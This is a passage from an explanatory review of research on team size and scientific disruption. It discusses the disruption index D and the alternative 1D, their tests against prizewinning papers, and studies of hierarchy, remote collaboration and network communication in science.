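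The adjustment for citation counts raises a similar problem and had a larger effect. Leibel and Bornmann treat citations as a confounder because a paper can be highly cited without being disruptive. But a paper is cited after its team has formed and published, so its citations can't have influenced the team's size. Teams' papers also attract more citations, so citations could be a mediator too. One defense of the adjustment is that citations partly reflect a topic's popularity, which could affect both team size and D. If the adjustment is wrong, though, the 60 models probably understate the small-team advantage.

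### How large is the effect?

More than three-quarters of the papers in the multiverse analysis had between two and seven authors. A team of seven scores about 5 percent of a standard deviation lower than a team of two, on the average estimate from the 60 models. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so an equivalent difference in height would be about 3 millimetres, or about 5 millimetres on the most negative estimate.

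Leibel and Bornmann compare this with the differences between individual scientists. An author at the 90th percentile for disruptiveness scores 30 percent of a standard deviation higher than the median author, a gap equivalent to about 2 centimetres in height. They conclude that, in practical terms, small and large teams contribute about equally to disruptive and developmental work. According to a summary of the version published in 2026, they found the small-team advantage robust but too small to justify far-reaching policy recommendations.

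This comparison probably somewhat understates the importance of the team effect. The sample has only about three papers per author, so one lucky paper can put someone in the top tenth, and the real differences between authors are likely to be smaller than 30 percent. Random variation in citing habits also spreads out the scores, which makes any real difference look small relative to the standard deviation.

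The original study and its critics report average effects that are closer in size than their conclusions suggest. Converted back into D, the average estimate from the 60 models is a drop of about 0.00012 per additional author, close to the 0.00017 that Wu and colleagues found in 2017 with their fullest set of controls. The two results look very different because they are reported in different units. Percentiles magnify a small shift in D, while the same shift looks small in standard deviations because a few extreme scores inflate the standard deviation.

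Neither unit is much help in judging the most disruptive 5 percent of papers, where solo work had its sixfold lead in the raw data from 2019. The regressions estimate average differences, and a tiny average difference could accompany either a large gap in that top group or almost none. When Lin and colleagues held the number of references fixed, they reported on the most developmental 5 percent but not on the most disruptive. A funder choosing team sizes for ordinary projects can reasonably ignore a difference equivalent to 3 millimetres of height, but one hoping to back a rare paper that overturns its field needs evidence about the top 5 percent, which none of these adjusted comparisons provides.

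## Does another measure of disruption reverse the result?

The re-analyses described so far kept D, or close variants of it, and changed the statistical analysis. Huang and Xie altered the reference lists of large numbers of papers, then replaced D with a new index. Each change made larger teams look more disruptive than small ones.

### Deleting references at random

Huang and Xie analysed about 47 million papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research publications. They included only papers published before 2020 with at least five references and one citation. Average D falls steeply as reference lists grow to about 30 works, turning negative at around 11, and stays close to zero beyond 30.

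To find out how much of this decline comes from the formula, they randomly shuffled the links between papers while keeping the number of citations each paper gave and received almost exactly the same. Shuffling destroys any trace of which papers displaced which, yet about 85 percent of the decline remained. However, D never became negative in the shuffled networks, so chance can explain why scores shrink towards zero as reference lists get longer, but not why they fall below zero.

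The two researchers then removed the differences in reference list length with a method they call reference balancing. Overall, short lists are more common among solo papers than team papers in their data, so they left the solo papers unchanged and deleted random references from the team papers until every team size had the same mix of list lengths. They recalculated D with citation windows from 2 to 30 years and with no time limit, and averaged the results of 12 repetitions. For papers from before 1990, D fell with team size without balancing and rose with team size after it, in every window.

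This is weaker evidence than it seems, because deleting references itself raises D, and only team papers lost any. Suppose 10 later papers cite a team's paper, and 8 of them also cite the older paper that the team improved on. The team's paper has one other reference, which no later paper cites. If no other papers cite the older paper, D is (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6. Now delete one of the two references at random. Half the time, this removes the uncited reference and D stays at −0.6. The other half, it removes the older paper and D rises to +1. The average is 0.2, so a clearly developmental paper now scores as disruptive on average, although the science and the later citations are the same.

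A team that had to shorten its reference list would probably drop a textbook before the paper it was building on. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion raises scores and changes which predecessors remain. They call the exercise a diagnostic and say it doesn't identify a cause. They still take the reversal as a sign that large teams are more disruptive, but deletion could produce the same reversal by raising scores.

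Their supplement also only partly supports the premise that large teams cite more. In each decade from the 1970s to the 1990s, solo papers had longer reference lists on average than papers of any other team size. In the 1980s, for example, solo papers averaged 24.7 references and papers with ten or more authors averaged 22.3. Across all decades, after adjusting for decade of publication, each additional author was associated with only 0.3 to 0.5 more references, a small difference given that lists averaged about 35 works or more in the 2010s. However, averages could hide a larger difference in how many papers have very short lists, and D is most sensitive for those papers.

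### Scoring one reference at a time

Instead of shortening the lists, the new index avoids adding the references together. Huang and Xie call it the One-Reference Disruption Index, or 1D. To calculate it, one picks a single reference and pretends that it is the only work the focal paper cites. N_F is then the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but not this reference, N_B the number that cite both, and N_R the number that cite only the reference. The score against that reference is

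d = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

One repeats this for every reference, and 1D is the average of the scores:

1D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

where n is the number of references. To save computing time, the researchers estimated the average from 30 random draws per paper. Because each score involves only one reference, a popular textbook in the list can no longer swamp the whole calculation with competing papers. It affects its own d and leaves the others alone.

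Average 1D rose from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. It rose in all four broad fields examined, in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s, and with every citation window. The size of the rise is less clear than its direction, because a caption in the supplement gives it as 0.019, about a third of the difference between those averages. The standard deviation of 1D between papers is about 0.15, so the rise is either 0.4 or about 0.13 standard deviations. The preferred models in the multiverse analysis imply that D falls by about 0.08 standard deviations between one author and ten, which is smaller than either estimate of the rise in 1D.

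These averages cover only papers with at least one citation. Among papers that otherwise had usable records, 39 percent of solo papers had no citations, compared with 14.5 percent of those with ten or more authors.

### Which index picks out the prizewinners?

To check whether the new index, which gives the opposite answer, deserves more trust, Huang and Xie tested both indices on six sets of papers that experts had already singled out. The sets were papers behind Nobel Prizes, Turing Awards in computer science and Lasker Awards in medicine, milestone papers from the *Physical Review* journals, *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, and papers that won "test of time" awards at computing conferences. Together they contained 1,399 papers, which Huang and Xie compared with about 41 million ordinary ones.

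Prizewinning papers are so rare that a rule calling every paper ordinary would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time, so the share of papers that an index classifies correctly is useless as a measure. Researchers instead use the AUC ("area under the curve"). They plot the share of prizewinning papers that score above a cut-off against the share of ordinary papers that do, moving the cut-off from the top of the scale to the bottom. The AUC is the area under the resulting curve.

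The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen prizewinning paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 1 means prizewinners always score higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, D's 83 percent success rate with the 2019 expert panel's papers is an AUC of 0.83.

On the six sets, 1D had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.98. D's AUCs ranged from 0.79 for Turing Award papers down to 0.26 for *Science*'s breakthroughs, where the ordinary paper scored higher about three times in four. 1D therefore looks decisively better than D on this test. But even an AUC of 0.98 is too low to find Nobel-winning work by score, because nearly 800,000 ordinary papers would rank above the average Nobel paper.

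Huang and Xie also argue that the 2019 finding fits badly with the size of prizewinning teams. Nobel papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same fields and decades. But a few giant collaborations can raise such an average substantially, since one paper with 1,000 authors in a set of 500 papers would raise it by two. Prize committees also reward important work, which can develop earlier ideas rather than disrupt them. The size of prizewinning teams is therefore weak evidence about whether large teams disrupt.

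The same problem affects the whole test. If many prizewinning papers are developmental, a good index of disruption should give those papers low scores, and an index that ranks nearly all prizewinners highly is probably measuring importance. Huang and Xie partly recognise this. They write that recognition can reflect influence or award conventions as well as disruption, and that they do not treat citation impact as disruption. They also warn that team size may stand in for resources, choice of topic or who chooses to collaborate, so their results do not show what would happen if a team added an author.

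### Why famous papers almost always get a positive 1D

The main example in Lin and colleagues' reply is a Nobel-winning 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues. It reported a Bose–Einstein condensate of sodium atoms, a state in which very cold atoms behave as a single quantum object. The paper's D is −0.55, so more than three-quarters of the papers that cite it also cite at least one of its references, but its 1D is +0.61. Of the 107 Nobel papers with a negative D, 106 have a positive 1D.

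The reason is in the formula. Let N be the number of later papers that cite the focal paper, a the number of those that also cite a particular reference, and b the number that cite the reference but not the focal paper. Then N_F = N − a, N_B = a and N_R = b, so the score against that reference is

d = (N − 2a) / (N + b)

This is negative only if a is more than half of N, and a can't exceed the total number of later papers that cite the reference. So a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the focal paper can never give a negative score, however heavily the focal paper built on it.

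Suppose 100 papers cite the focal paper and 40 cite the reference. Then d is positive however many papers cite both. It ranges from (100 − 80)/(100 + 0) = +0.20, if all 40 also cite the focal paper, to (100 − 0)/(100 + 40) = +0.71, if none of them do.

A major predecessor can still produce a negative d, but 1D gives it no more weight than any other reference. Take a paper with 100 citations and ten references. One reference is the theory that it extends, which 90 of the 100 papers also cite, along with 10 papers that don't cite the focal paper. This gives (100 − 180)/110 = −0.73. The other nine references are minor. Each has 10 citations, all from among those same 90 papers, and each gives (100 − 20)/100 = +0.80. Then

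1D = (−0.73 + 9 × 0.80) / 10 = +0.65

D = (10 − 90) / (10 + 90 + 10) = −0.73

Nine out of ten later authors treat this paper as an addition to the older theory, but its 1D is strongly positive because only a minority of them cite any given minor reference.

Authors often leave out minor references, whether or not anything has replaced them. The 90 papers that leave one out therefore don't show that the focal paper was sufficient without it, as a defense of 1D would require. D comes closer to the usual meaning of disruption because it depends mostly on the main predecessor. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) describes this kind of disruption as relative innovation, in which a newer answer replaces an older answer to the same question.

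An obvious remedy would be to weight each reference by its citations, so that the main predecessor counts for more. In the example, this would lower 1D from 0.65 to about zero. Huang and Xie report no results for a weighted version, so it isn't clear whether the rise they found with team size depends on giving minor references equal weight.

Measuring disruption with 1D may well reverse the result. Large teams' papers attract more citations, and 1D is nearly always positive for well-cited papers, so extra citations mostly raise it. Adding minor references also raises it. The paper in the example would have a 1D of 0.72 if it had 19 minor references instead of nine. So 1D would tend to rise with team size even if large and small teams displaced their main predecessors equally often. Comparing teams whose papers have the same number of citations would show how much of the rise is due to citations.

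The sodium paper is a complicated example because another group had made a condensate from rubidium a few months earlier, and both results contributed to the same Nobel Prize. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found that D gives conflicting scores to simultaneous discoveries. If the second group to publish cites the first, and later authors cite both, the second paper will look developmental even if the two groups worked independently. The sodium paper's D of −0.55 may partly reflect who published first. The objection to 1D doesn't depend on this case, because it follows from the formula for any paper with many citations and mostly minor references.

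Lin and colleagues also showed that D does better on the prize test if one ignores its sign. Its distance from zero separates prizewinning papers from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.89. Major papers lie at both ends of the scale, so a test based on the assumption that they all lie at the disruptive end makes D look worse than it is. But the improvement is not much evidence that D measures disruption, because distance from zero partly reflects how many citations a paper has.

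### A comparison with plain citation counts

If prizes mainly reward important work, the number of citations is the simplest index to try. Huang and Xie checked that the number of references alone can't identify prizewinners, and found AUCs between 0.31 and 0.65. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) made the comparison with citations in November, in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*. They scored 10.7 million papers from 1990 to 2020 in another database, Microsoft Academic Graph, and used five of the same six kinds of recognition. The table gives their AUCs.

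| Recognised papers | Number | D | 1D | Citation count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 35 | 0.632 | 0.725 | 0.825 |
| Lasker Awards | 196 | 0.305 | 0.900 | 0.969 |
| Nobel Prize | 63 | 0.532 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 51 | 0.621 | 0.876 | 0.985 |
| *Science* breakthroughs | 247 | 0.248 | 0.911 | 0.987 |

Citation counts did better than either index on every set. Zhou and colleagues then combined each index with the citation count. Adding 1D made no difference for four sets and raised the AUC by 0.005 for the *Physical Review* milestones. Adding D raised the AUC by 0.025 for the 35 Turing Award papers and by almost nothing elsewhere.

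This doesn't prove that 1D contains no information beyond citations, because an AUC of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement. Zhou and colleagues compare the test to expecting a general fitness score for schoolchildren to identify future world champions. They want larger collections of papers that experts consider disruptive but that are not famous enough to win a Nobel Prize. Still, the main reason to trust 1D over D was its success at identifying prizewinners, and a plain citation count, which is not a measure of disruption, identifies them better.

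The figures for D also vary a lot between the two studies. For Lasker papers, its AUC was 0.60 in Huang and Xie's data and 0.31 in Zhou's, while for *Physical Review* milestones it was 0.40 and 0.62. The studies covered different years and selections of papers. Some of these sets contain only a few dozen papers, so D's result on any one award is weak evidence for or against it.

Review articles provide another check, since they usually summarise existing work and should look more developmental than original research. They do when measured by D, but they had a higher average 1D than original papers. This is expected of an index that gives higher scores to papers with long lists of minor references, because later authors often cite a review instead of the papers it covers. 1D does have the advantage of being more stable over time. More than 60 percent of papers had a higher D ten years after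 publication than after five, while 1D had no clear trend.

### Does D depend on the length of the reference list?

The October papers also disagree about whether D depends on the length of a paper's reference list. Huang and Xie found that D falls steeply as the list gets longer, while Lin and colleagues found no systematic dependence. In Zhou's data, papers with more references tended to have lower D and higher 1D, and the correlation was stronger for 1D. On this evidence, D does depend on list length, and replacing it with 1D makes the dependence stronger.

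Differences between the samples may explain much of the disagreement. Huang and Xie used 47 million papers with at least five references each, and roughly 16 percent had between five and nine. Their curve falls mostly over short reference lists and is nearly flat from about 30 references. Lin and colleagues used 9.4 million articles and compared team sizes at 20, 30 and 40 references, mostly on or near the flat part of that curve. A sample with few very short lists would show little trend even if D depends on length as Huang and Xie describe.

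This also makes the comparison at fixed lengths more useful than random deletion for judging team size, because it uses the references that authors chose. In that comparison, large teams were more likely than solo authors to produce strongly developmental papers. But the original finding was also that small teams disrupt more, which the reply's title, *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, leaves out. Large teams could produce more of the most developmental papers and also more of the most disruptive ones. The reply gives good reasons to reject 1D, but that doesn't establish that small teams disrupt more.

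### Are breakthroughs disruptive at all?

*Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* (Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, 2026) checks D against expert opinion using a survey instead of prizes. Researchers in Norway answered questions about three of their own papers from 2015 to 2018, one highly cited, one moderately cited and one little cited. They scored each paper for importance, originality and solidity, and said whether they would call it groundbreaking.

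After exclusions, the data covered 1,214 papers by 459 people, who called 27 percent of them groundbreaking. Those papers tended to have high ratings for importance and originality. But when Leibel and colleagues compared papers by the same person, adjusting for field, year, type of contribution and number of references, the groundbreaking papers had a slightly lower D than the others. The gap was 0.0026, or a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. It doubled to 0.0053 among the 416 papers with the most complete citation records. The version of D that requires five shared references showed no clear difference.

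People may overrate their own work, and the survey left "groundbreaking" undefined. The five-year citation window is also short for work that displaces earlier research slowly. But the result makes sense if most breakthroughs extend earlier research. Leibel and colleagues cite an analysis of 335 papers among *Science*'s breakthroughs of the year, in which Wuestman, Hoekman and Frenken classed 77 percent as answering a known question in line with existing theory and only 11 percent as challenging the literature of their time.

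That analysis changes how we should read the prize tests. D had its lowest AUCs on the *Science* breakthroughs, 0.26 in one study and 0.25 in the other. If nearly nine in ten of those papers agreed with earlier work, low disruption scores are roughly what we should expect from a working index. The AUC of 0.95 that Huang and Xie report for 1D on the same kind of papers is then evidence against 1D as a measure of disruption, even if it identifies important work well.

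In *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, Leibel and Bornmann (2023) reviewed earlier tests of D against expert judgement and found that these, too, were inconclusive, although the version requiring five shared references agreed with experts better than the original. This is a problem for the small-team finding, because using that version did more than any other choice in the multiverse analysis to make large teams look disruptive. But many of the tests relied on Nobel Prizes, milestone papers or editors' favourites, so here too an index may have scored well by tracking importance rather than disruption.

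Larrègue and Gingras would reject 1D along with D. They think researchers should work out what they mean by disruption before searching for better citation indices, and they compare the current search to refining a hygrometer, which measures humidity, to get a better reading of temperature. They were responding to an article in *Science* that used D to link ageing scientists with less disruptive research and then suggested rethinking retirement norms. In that article's data, the ten countries with the largest shares of disruptive papers published about 1,800 papers each on average, while the ten with the smallest shares published about 27,000. Small research systems look more disruptive than large ones, as small teams do, but explanations based on how a team reaches agreement or takes risks don't obviously apply to a whole country.

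The dispute over 1D supports their point about defining the concept first, since the main test of 1D used papers chosen for their importance. Citations may still be able to measure disruption. The 2019 panel was small, but it was the only one of these tests in which experts judged disruption itself, and D did fairly well on it. Calculating 1D for the same papers would compare the two indices more fairly than any list of prizewinners could.

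## What besides size affects what a group discovers?

Ten researchers might plan their work together in the same building, or a professor might direct nine assistants in three countries. Both teams have the same author count, so researchers have also studied how teams divide the work, where their members are, and whether they have worked together before.

Most of these studies measure results with D, so they share its weaknesses, such as its sensitivity to the length of reference lists. Some also report results that don't depend on D, and those deserve more weight.

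### Flat and hierarchical teams

Some journals require authors to state who did what. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, collected 89,575 of these statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. They counted an author as a leader if that person had conceived, designed, led, supervised, coordinated, interpreted or written up the research. Their L-ratio is the number of leaders divided by the number of authors. A team of ten with two leaders has an L-ratio of 0.2 and is "tall", or hierarchical, while one with eight leaders has an L-ratio of 0.8 and is "flat".

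Most papers have no such statement, so Xu and his co-authors trained a neural network to guess who had led a project from information such as each author's seniority and publication record. They then applied it to 16.4 million papers. In tests, the predicted L-ratios correlated at 0.66 with the real ones, so they captured a little under half of the variation.

Flat teams produced more novel and less developmental papers. Their papers drew fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. These differences remained when the researchers compared the same person's papers from different teams and adjusted for team size, grants and career age. Only the development result depends on D, because the researchers measured development by reversing D and novelty by how rarely a paper's topics appear together.

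Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do more heads imply better performance?*, found the opposite for disruption. They defined leadership more narrowly, counting only authors who had "conceived and designed the experiments", and read the roles directly from the contribution statements of 141,550 papers in PLOS journals. Papers were less disruptive when a larger share of their authors had conceived the work. After adjustment for team size, field, year and number of references, papers with a share of 70 percent scored just under 3 percentile points lower on D than papers with a share of 20 percent. In the same model, having eight more authors was associated with a drop of about the same size.

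*Not Just Large* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflict to the two definitions. Perhaps it helps to share the work of managing a project but not the work of conceiving its central idea. That is plausible, but the studies also used different journals and different adjustments. Until someone applies both definitions to the same papers, we can't tell from D whether hierarchy helps or hurts, and the novelty result is the better evidence for flat teams.

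Liu and her co-authors also found that larger teams were more hierarchical, with lower L-ratios, in all 15 countries they studied. But teams of the same size also differed between countries. Tall teams wrote 45 percent of the papers from China and 20 percent of those from the United States. On average, the L-ratio was 0.197 lower in China, Japan and South Korea than elsewhere, and adjusting for team size only reduced the gap to 0.166. Comparing large teams with small ones therefore partly means comparing tall teams with flat ones, to a degree that depends on which countries the papers come from.

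### Remote and on-site teams

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compared teams working in one city with teams spread across several, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. Papers by on-site teams had a positive D 28 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when the members were on average more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the share fell from 67 to 55 percent.

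Most of this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for field, period, team size, the authors' experience and disciplines, how much their professional networks overlapped, and who the individual authors were. The probability of a positive D then fell only from 20.4 to 19.5 percent for papers and from 58.2 to 56.5 percent for patents. The gap shrank partly because these figures cover all remote teams, not only the most distant ones. Still, the remaining gap for papers is less than one percentage point, and a small difference in citing habits could produce it, since the adjustments don't include the number of references.

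The study has stronger evidence about what people do in remote teams. Among its subjects were 21,373 scientists who had published with both on-site and remote teams. They helped conceive the research in 63 percent of their on-site projects but only 51 percent of their remote ones, while their share of experimental work barely changed (42 and 43 percent). Junior and senior scientists were also less likely to develop ideas together in remote teams. Two remote co-authors with similar citation records conceived the research together 33 percent of the time, but this fell to 23 percent when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. In on-site teams, the rate stayed at about 34 percent regardless of the citation gap.

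These figures about roles don't depend on D, but they don't prove that distance keeps people from contributing ideas, because a distant group may recruit someone specifically to supply data or run a test. Lin and colleagues suggest that remote teams are less disruptive because fewer members help conceive the work, but Zhao and colleagues found that in the PLOS papers, teams in which fewer members did so were more disruptive.

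*Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) holds team size constant by following the same groups of authors before and after at least one member moved to another institution. A team counted as disruptive if its average D was in the top tenth. After a team split up geographically, its chance of being disruptive fell by 0.6 percentage points, compared with a typical yearly rate of about 10 percent.

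That average combines periods with very different results. The penalty for distance was clear before 2010, disappeared in the following decade, and became a small advantage after 2015. It was also smaller in countries with better broadband. Chen and his co-authors think that video calls, shared documents and chat software explain the change. Lin and colleagues, however, found a penalty in every period, although the two studies share an author, Carl Benedikt Frey. Recent papers have had less time to collect citations, so the evidence is weaker for the reversal than for the earlier penalty. If the reversal is real, distance matters mainly because it makes communication harder, and better tools can remove the problem.

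### New and repeated collaborations

*The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research* (Zeng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) studied 482,566 physics papers. It defined a team's freshness as the share of its members who had never written a paper with any of the others. Fresher teams had higher D at all three team sizes examined in detail (two, four and eight authors).

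D showed its usual decline with team size among teams in which everyone had worked with a teammate before, but it rose with size among entirely new teams. The overall trend still favoured small teams because most large teams are not new. Of two-author teams, 54 percent were entirely new, compared with 4.6 percent of eight-author teams.

An invented example shows how this could create a false effect of size. Suppose that entirely new teams have an average D of 0.02 and all other teams have an average of −0.01, however large they are. The overall averages would then be

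- two authors: 0.54 × 0.02 + 0.46 × (−0.01) = 0.006
- eight authors: 0.046 × 0.02 + 0.954 × (−0.01) = −0.009

Pairs look disruptive and groups of eight look developmental, even though size makes no difference.

But freshness may not be the cause either. Zeng and colleagues point out that a scientist who already has an unusual idea may look for new partners to pursue it. D also tends to penalise established teams. A team's fifth paper usually cites its first four, and later authors often cite several papers from the series together, which makes the fifth look developmental. It may be developmental, but that doesn't show that the team can no longer produce new ideas.

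Patents provide some evidence that doesn't depend on D. According to *Revealing the Intricate Effect of Collaboration on Innovation*, the patents with the greatest impact are typically among the first ten that a group of inventors files together. This is weaker support than it sounds, because if most groups file fewer than ten patents together, most of their unsuccessful patents will be among the first ten too.

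### Does "synergy" explain the effect of size?

Zheng and Hou (2025), in *Synergy, not size*, report that how well people collaborate accounts for 75 to 85 percent of the link between team size and disruption. They analysed 14.3 million papers in 19 fields. The figure was 74.8 percent in computer science, 81.5 percent in physics and 84.4 percent in biology. If this were right, managers could worry much less about team size and concentrate on how well their teams work together.

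However, Zheng and Hou did not observe how well anyone worked together. They calculated synergy from how common each team size is in a field, on the assumption that researchers tend to choose the sizes that work best for them. Let p(g) be the share of all authorships in the field that belong to papers with g authors. The synergy of a team of size g is then

R(g) = g × p(g) / (sum of the squares of all the shares)

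Suppose that 20 percent of a field's authorships are on solo papers, 50 percent are on three-author papers, and 30 percent are on six-author papers. The squares of these shares add up to 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.38. Synergy is therefore 1 × 0.2 / 0.38 = 0.5 for solo authors, 3 × 0.5 / 0.38 = 3.9 for teams of three, and 6 × 0.3 / 0.38 = 4.7 for teams of six. Zheng and Hou fit a smooth curve to such values and read each paper's synergy from it.

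Within a field, Zheng and Hou's synergy score depends only on team size, so every six-author paper gets the same score, whether its authors inspired one another or never spoke. Their finding that synergy "mediates" the effect of size therefore mostly shows that the relationship between size and disruption is curved. Team size also kept a statistically significant direct effect in 18 of the 19 fields. Common team sizes may not be the ones that work best, because grants, equipment and local customs about authorship also affect them.

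They also report that papers with a "key author" had disruption scores 561 percent higher. The percentage is so large partly because the average score is close to zero; the estimated difference was about 0.015. One way to qualify as a key author was to have a record of high disruption scores, so some of the difference could come from stable citing habits. The study measured disruption using the version of D that requires five shared references, with a five-year citation window, so even with a better measure of synergy, the results would still be subject to the problems of D.

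### Why might a larger group do better?

Some discoveries need more knowledge than one person can acquire. In *The burden of knowledge and the "death of the renaissance man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that this problem grows as science advances. Researchers have to learn what is already known before they can add to it, so as knowledge accumulates they must study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists need collaborators. Chen and colleagues summarise his evidence that inventors' age at first patent has risen and that research teams have grown.

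Suppose a problem requires eight specialisms and each takes three years to learn. One person would need 24 years to prepare, while four people who each learned two specialisms would need six years. If each specialism later took four years to learn, one person would need 32 years, a team of four would need eight years, and a team of eight would need four years. Teams would therefore grow as knowledge accumulated, even if individuals were better at having original ideas.

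Problems that need many specialists may be most common in mature fields, where there is a lot of earlier work to cite. This could also help explain why large teams look developmental. Splitting up a team working on such a problem wouldn't make its work more disruptive, and might make the problem impossible to solve.

The burden of knowledge is also one proposed explanation for the apparent decline of disruptive work. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) list 105 studies of that decline. One covered 308,000 US patents and found that accumulated knowledge had a negative overall effect on innovation. Wu, Wu and colleagues also list team size and remote collaboration as proposed explanations, and conclude that researchers have not established any one explanation as the main cause.

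More people also bring more ideas to combine. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and 100 can form 4,950. But people can only use these combinations if they understand enough of one another's work, and communication takes time. If everyone on a team has to talk to everyone else, a team of 4 needs 6 lines of communication and a team of 20 needs 190. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that the need to coordinate limits how far people can usefully divide their work. If one of the 20 coordinated the others, the team would need only 19 lines, which may be one reason large teams tend to be hierarchical.

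Laboratory experiments suggest that the task matters too. Zhao and colleagues cite one in which groups did better than individuals at working out which number each letter in a code stood for, and another in which groups did not always beat individuals at judging what they saw. A group can check a proposed answer to a code puzzle and drop it if it fails. When answers are hard to check, a confident member may persuade the others to accept a wrong one.

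A larger group can therefore help in two ways. Members who know different things may together solve problems that none of them could solve alone. If they all know the same things, adding members mainly adds more attempts. The value of those extra attempts depends on how different they are, which depends partly on how the members communicate.

### When can sharing results do harm?

*The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) uses a computer model to show how sharing good results as quickly as possible can backfire for researchers.

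Suppose 100 people are trying to improve a recipe that consists of 20 yes-or-no choices. There are about a million possible recipes, and the choices interact, so adding lemon may improve one recipe and ruin another. Each person starts with a random recipe. In every round, they look at their contacts' recipes and copy the best one if it beats their own. Otherwise, they change one choice in their own recipe and keep the change if it helps.

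If everyone can see everyone else's recipe, all 100 people copy the best starting recipe in the first round. The group improves immediately, but it now has one starting point instead of 100. It soon reaches a recipe that no single change can improve, even though a very different recipe might be much better. If the people instead stand in a line and see only their immediate neighbours' recipes, a good recipe takes 99 rounds to travel from one end to the other. In the meantime, people further along keep improving their own recipes, and one of them may find something better. The well-connected group is ahead early on, but the poorly connected one does better in the end.

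In this model, nobody is ever wrong about how good a recipe is. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) examines a different danger, the spread of misleading evidence. In Zollman's model, scientists choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Those who think the new method is probably better test it. The others stay with the established method and learn about the new one only from their colleagues' results.

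Suppose the established method works half the time, and the new one works either 60 percent or 40 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each success with the new method multiplies the odds that it is the better one by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The new method is better, but only two scientists, Ana and Ben, believe this, each with 70 percent confidence.

Ana tries the method ten times and has bad luck, with three successes and seven failures. Her four extra failures divide the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5. Ben gets five successes and five failures, which leaves the odds unchanged. If Ana and Ben share their results, both drop from 70 to 32 percent confidence and stop testing. Nobody else was testing the method, so no new evidence arrives and the community stays wrong. If Ben doesn't hear about Ana's results, he remains 70 percent confident and keeps testing, and his later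 results can persuade everyone else.

In Zollman's simulations, communities with less communication were more reliable in some circumstances, but they took longer to agree. A lecture from the University of Washington applies this idea to stomach ulcers. Researchers largely abandoned the theory that bacteria cause ulcers after a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the theory in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. If the 1954 study had been less influential, some researchers might have kept looking and found the cause earlier.

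In 2010 Zollman described the goal as "transient diversity", in which scientists pursue different theories for long enough to avoid dropping a good one too soon, but the variety does "not stay around so long as to hinder the convergence to one action" (quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*). Limiting communication or giving scientists strong initial beliefs can preserve variety, but doing both kept the community divided for too long and worked worse than doing either alone. Wu and O'Connor also warn, in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, that measures to preserve variety can delay agreement on the correct theory.

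*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limiting communication helps in Zollman's model only when the community is small, each round produces little evidence, and the two methods are nearly equally good. Otherwise, sharing everything is about as reliable and much faster.

The example with Ana and Ben shows why. With ten trials of a method that works 60 percent of the time, a scientist gets more failures than successes about 17 percent of the time. With 100 trials, this happens less than 2 percent of the time. When experiments are informative, a community rarely has enough bad luck to make it give up. Many important problems may still fall inside the narrow range, because early evidence for an unusual idea is often weak and few people are working on it. But people usually can't tell in advance which problems these are, so the model doesn't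 justify a general rule against sharing.

The objection doesn't apply in the same way to Lazer and Friedman's model, because more accurate evidence doesn't help a group that has copied a good recipe too early. A different challenge to the model comes from 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for solutions to a complex problem. Groups with faster networks did better, even though the problem had features that should have favoured slower ones. The participants changed how much they explored depending on their network, while the people in the model follow fixed rules. So whether fast sharing does harm depends on whether people keep exploring after they see a good solution.

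### How much are similar attempts worth?

A simple calculation separates the effect of the number of attempts from the effect of their similarity. Suppose the quality of each attempt is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that only the best attempt matters, as when many people look for a proof and one success is enough. If the draws are independent, the best of 10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.51, and the best of 10,000 averages 3.85. Even with independent attempts, going from 100 to 10,000 adds less than going from one to 10.

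Now suppose that every pair of attempts has a correlation of r, perhaps because everyone learned from the same textbooks. Each draw can then be written as the sum of a shared part and an individual part:

quality = √r × (shared draw) + √(1 − r) × (individual draw)

The shared part is the same for every attempt and averages zero, so it adds nothing to the expected best. More attempts help only through the individual parts, so the expected best is the value for independent attempts multiplied by √(1 − r).

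| Number of attempts | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.93 | 1.22 |

When attempts have a correlation of 0.75, the best of 10,000 averages 1.93, about the same as the best of 23 independent attempts. The best of ten independent attempts averages 1.54, which is higher than the average for the best of 10,000 attempts with a correlation of 0.9.

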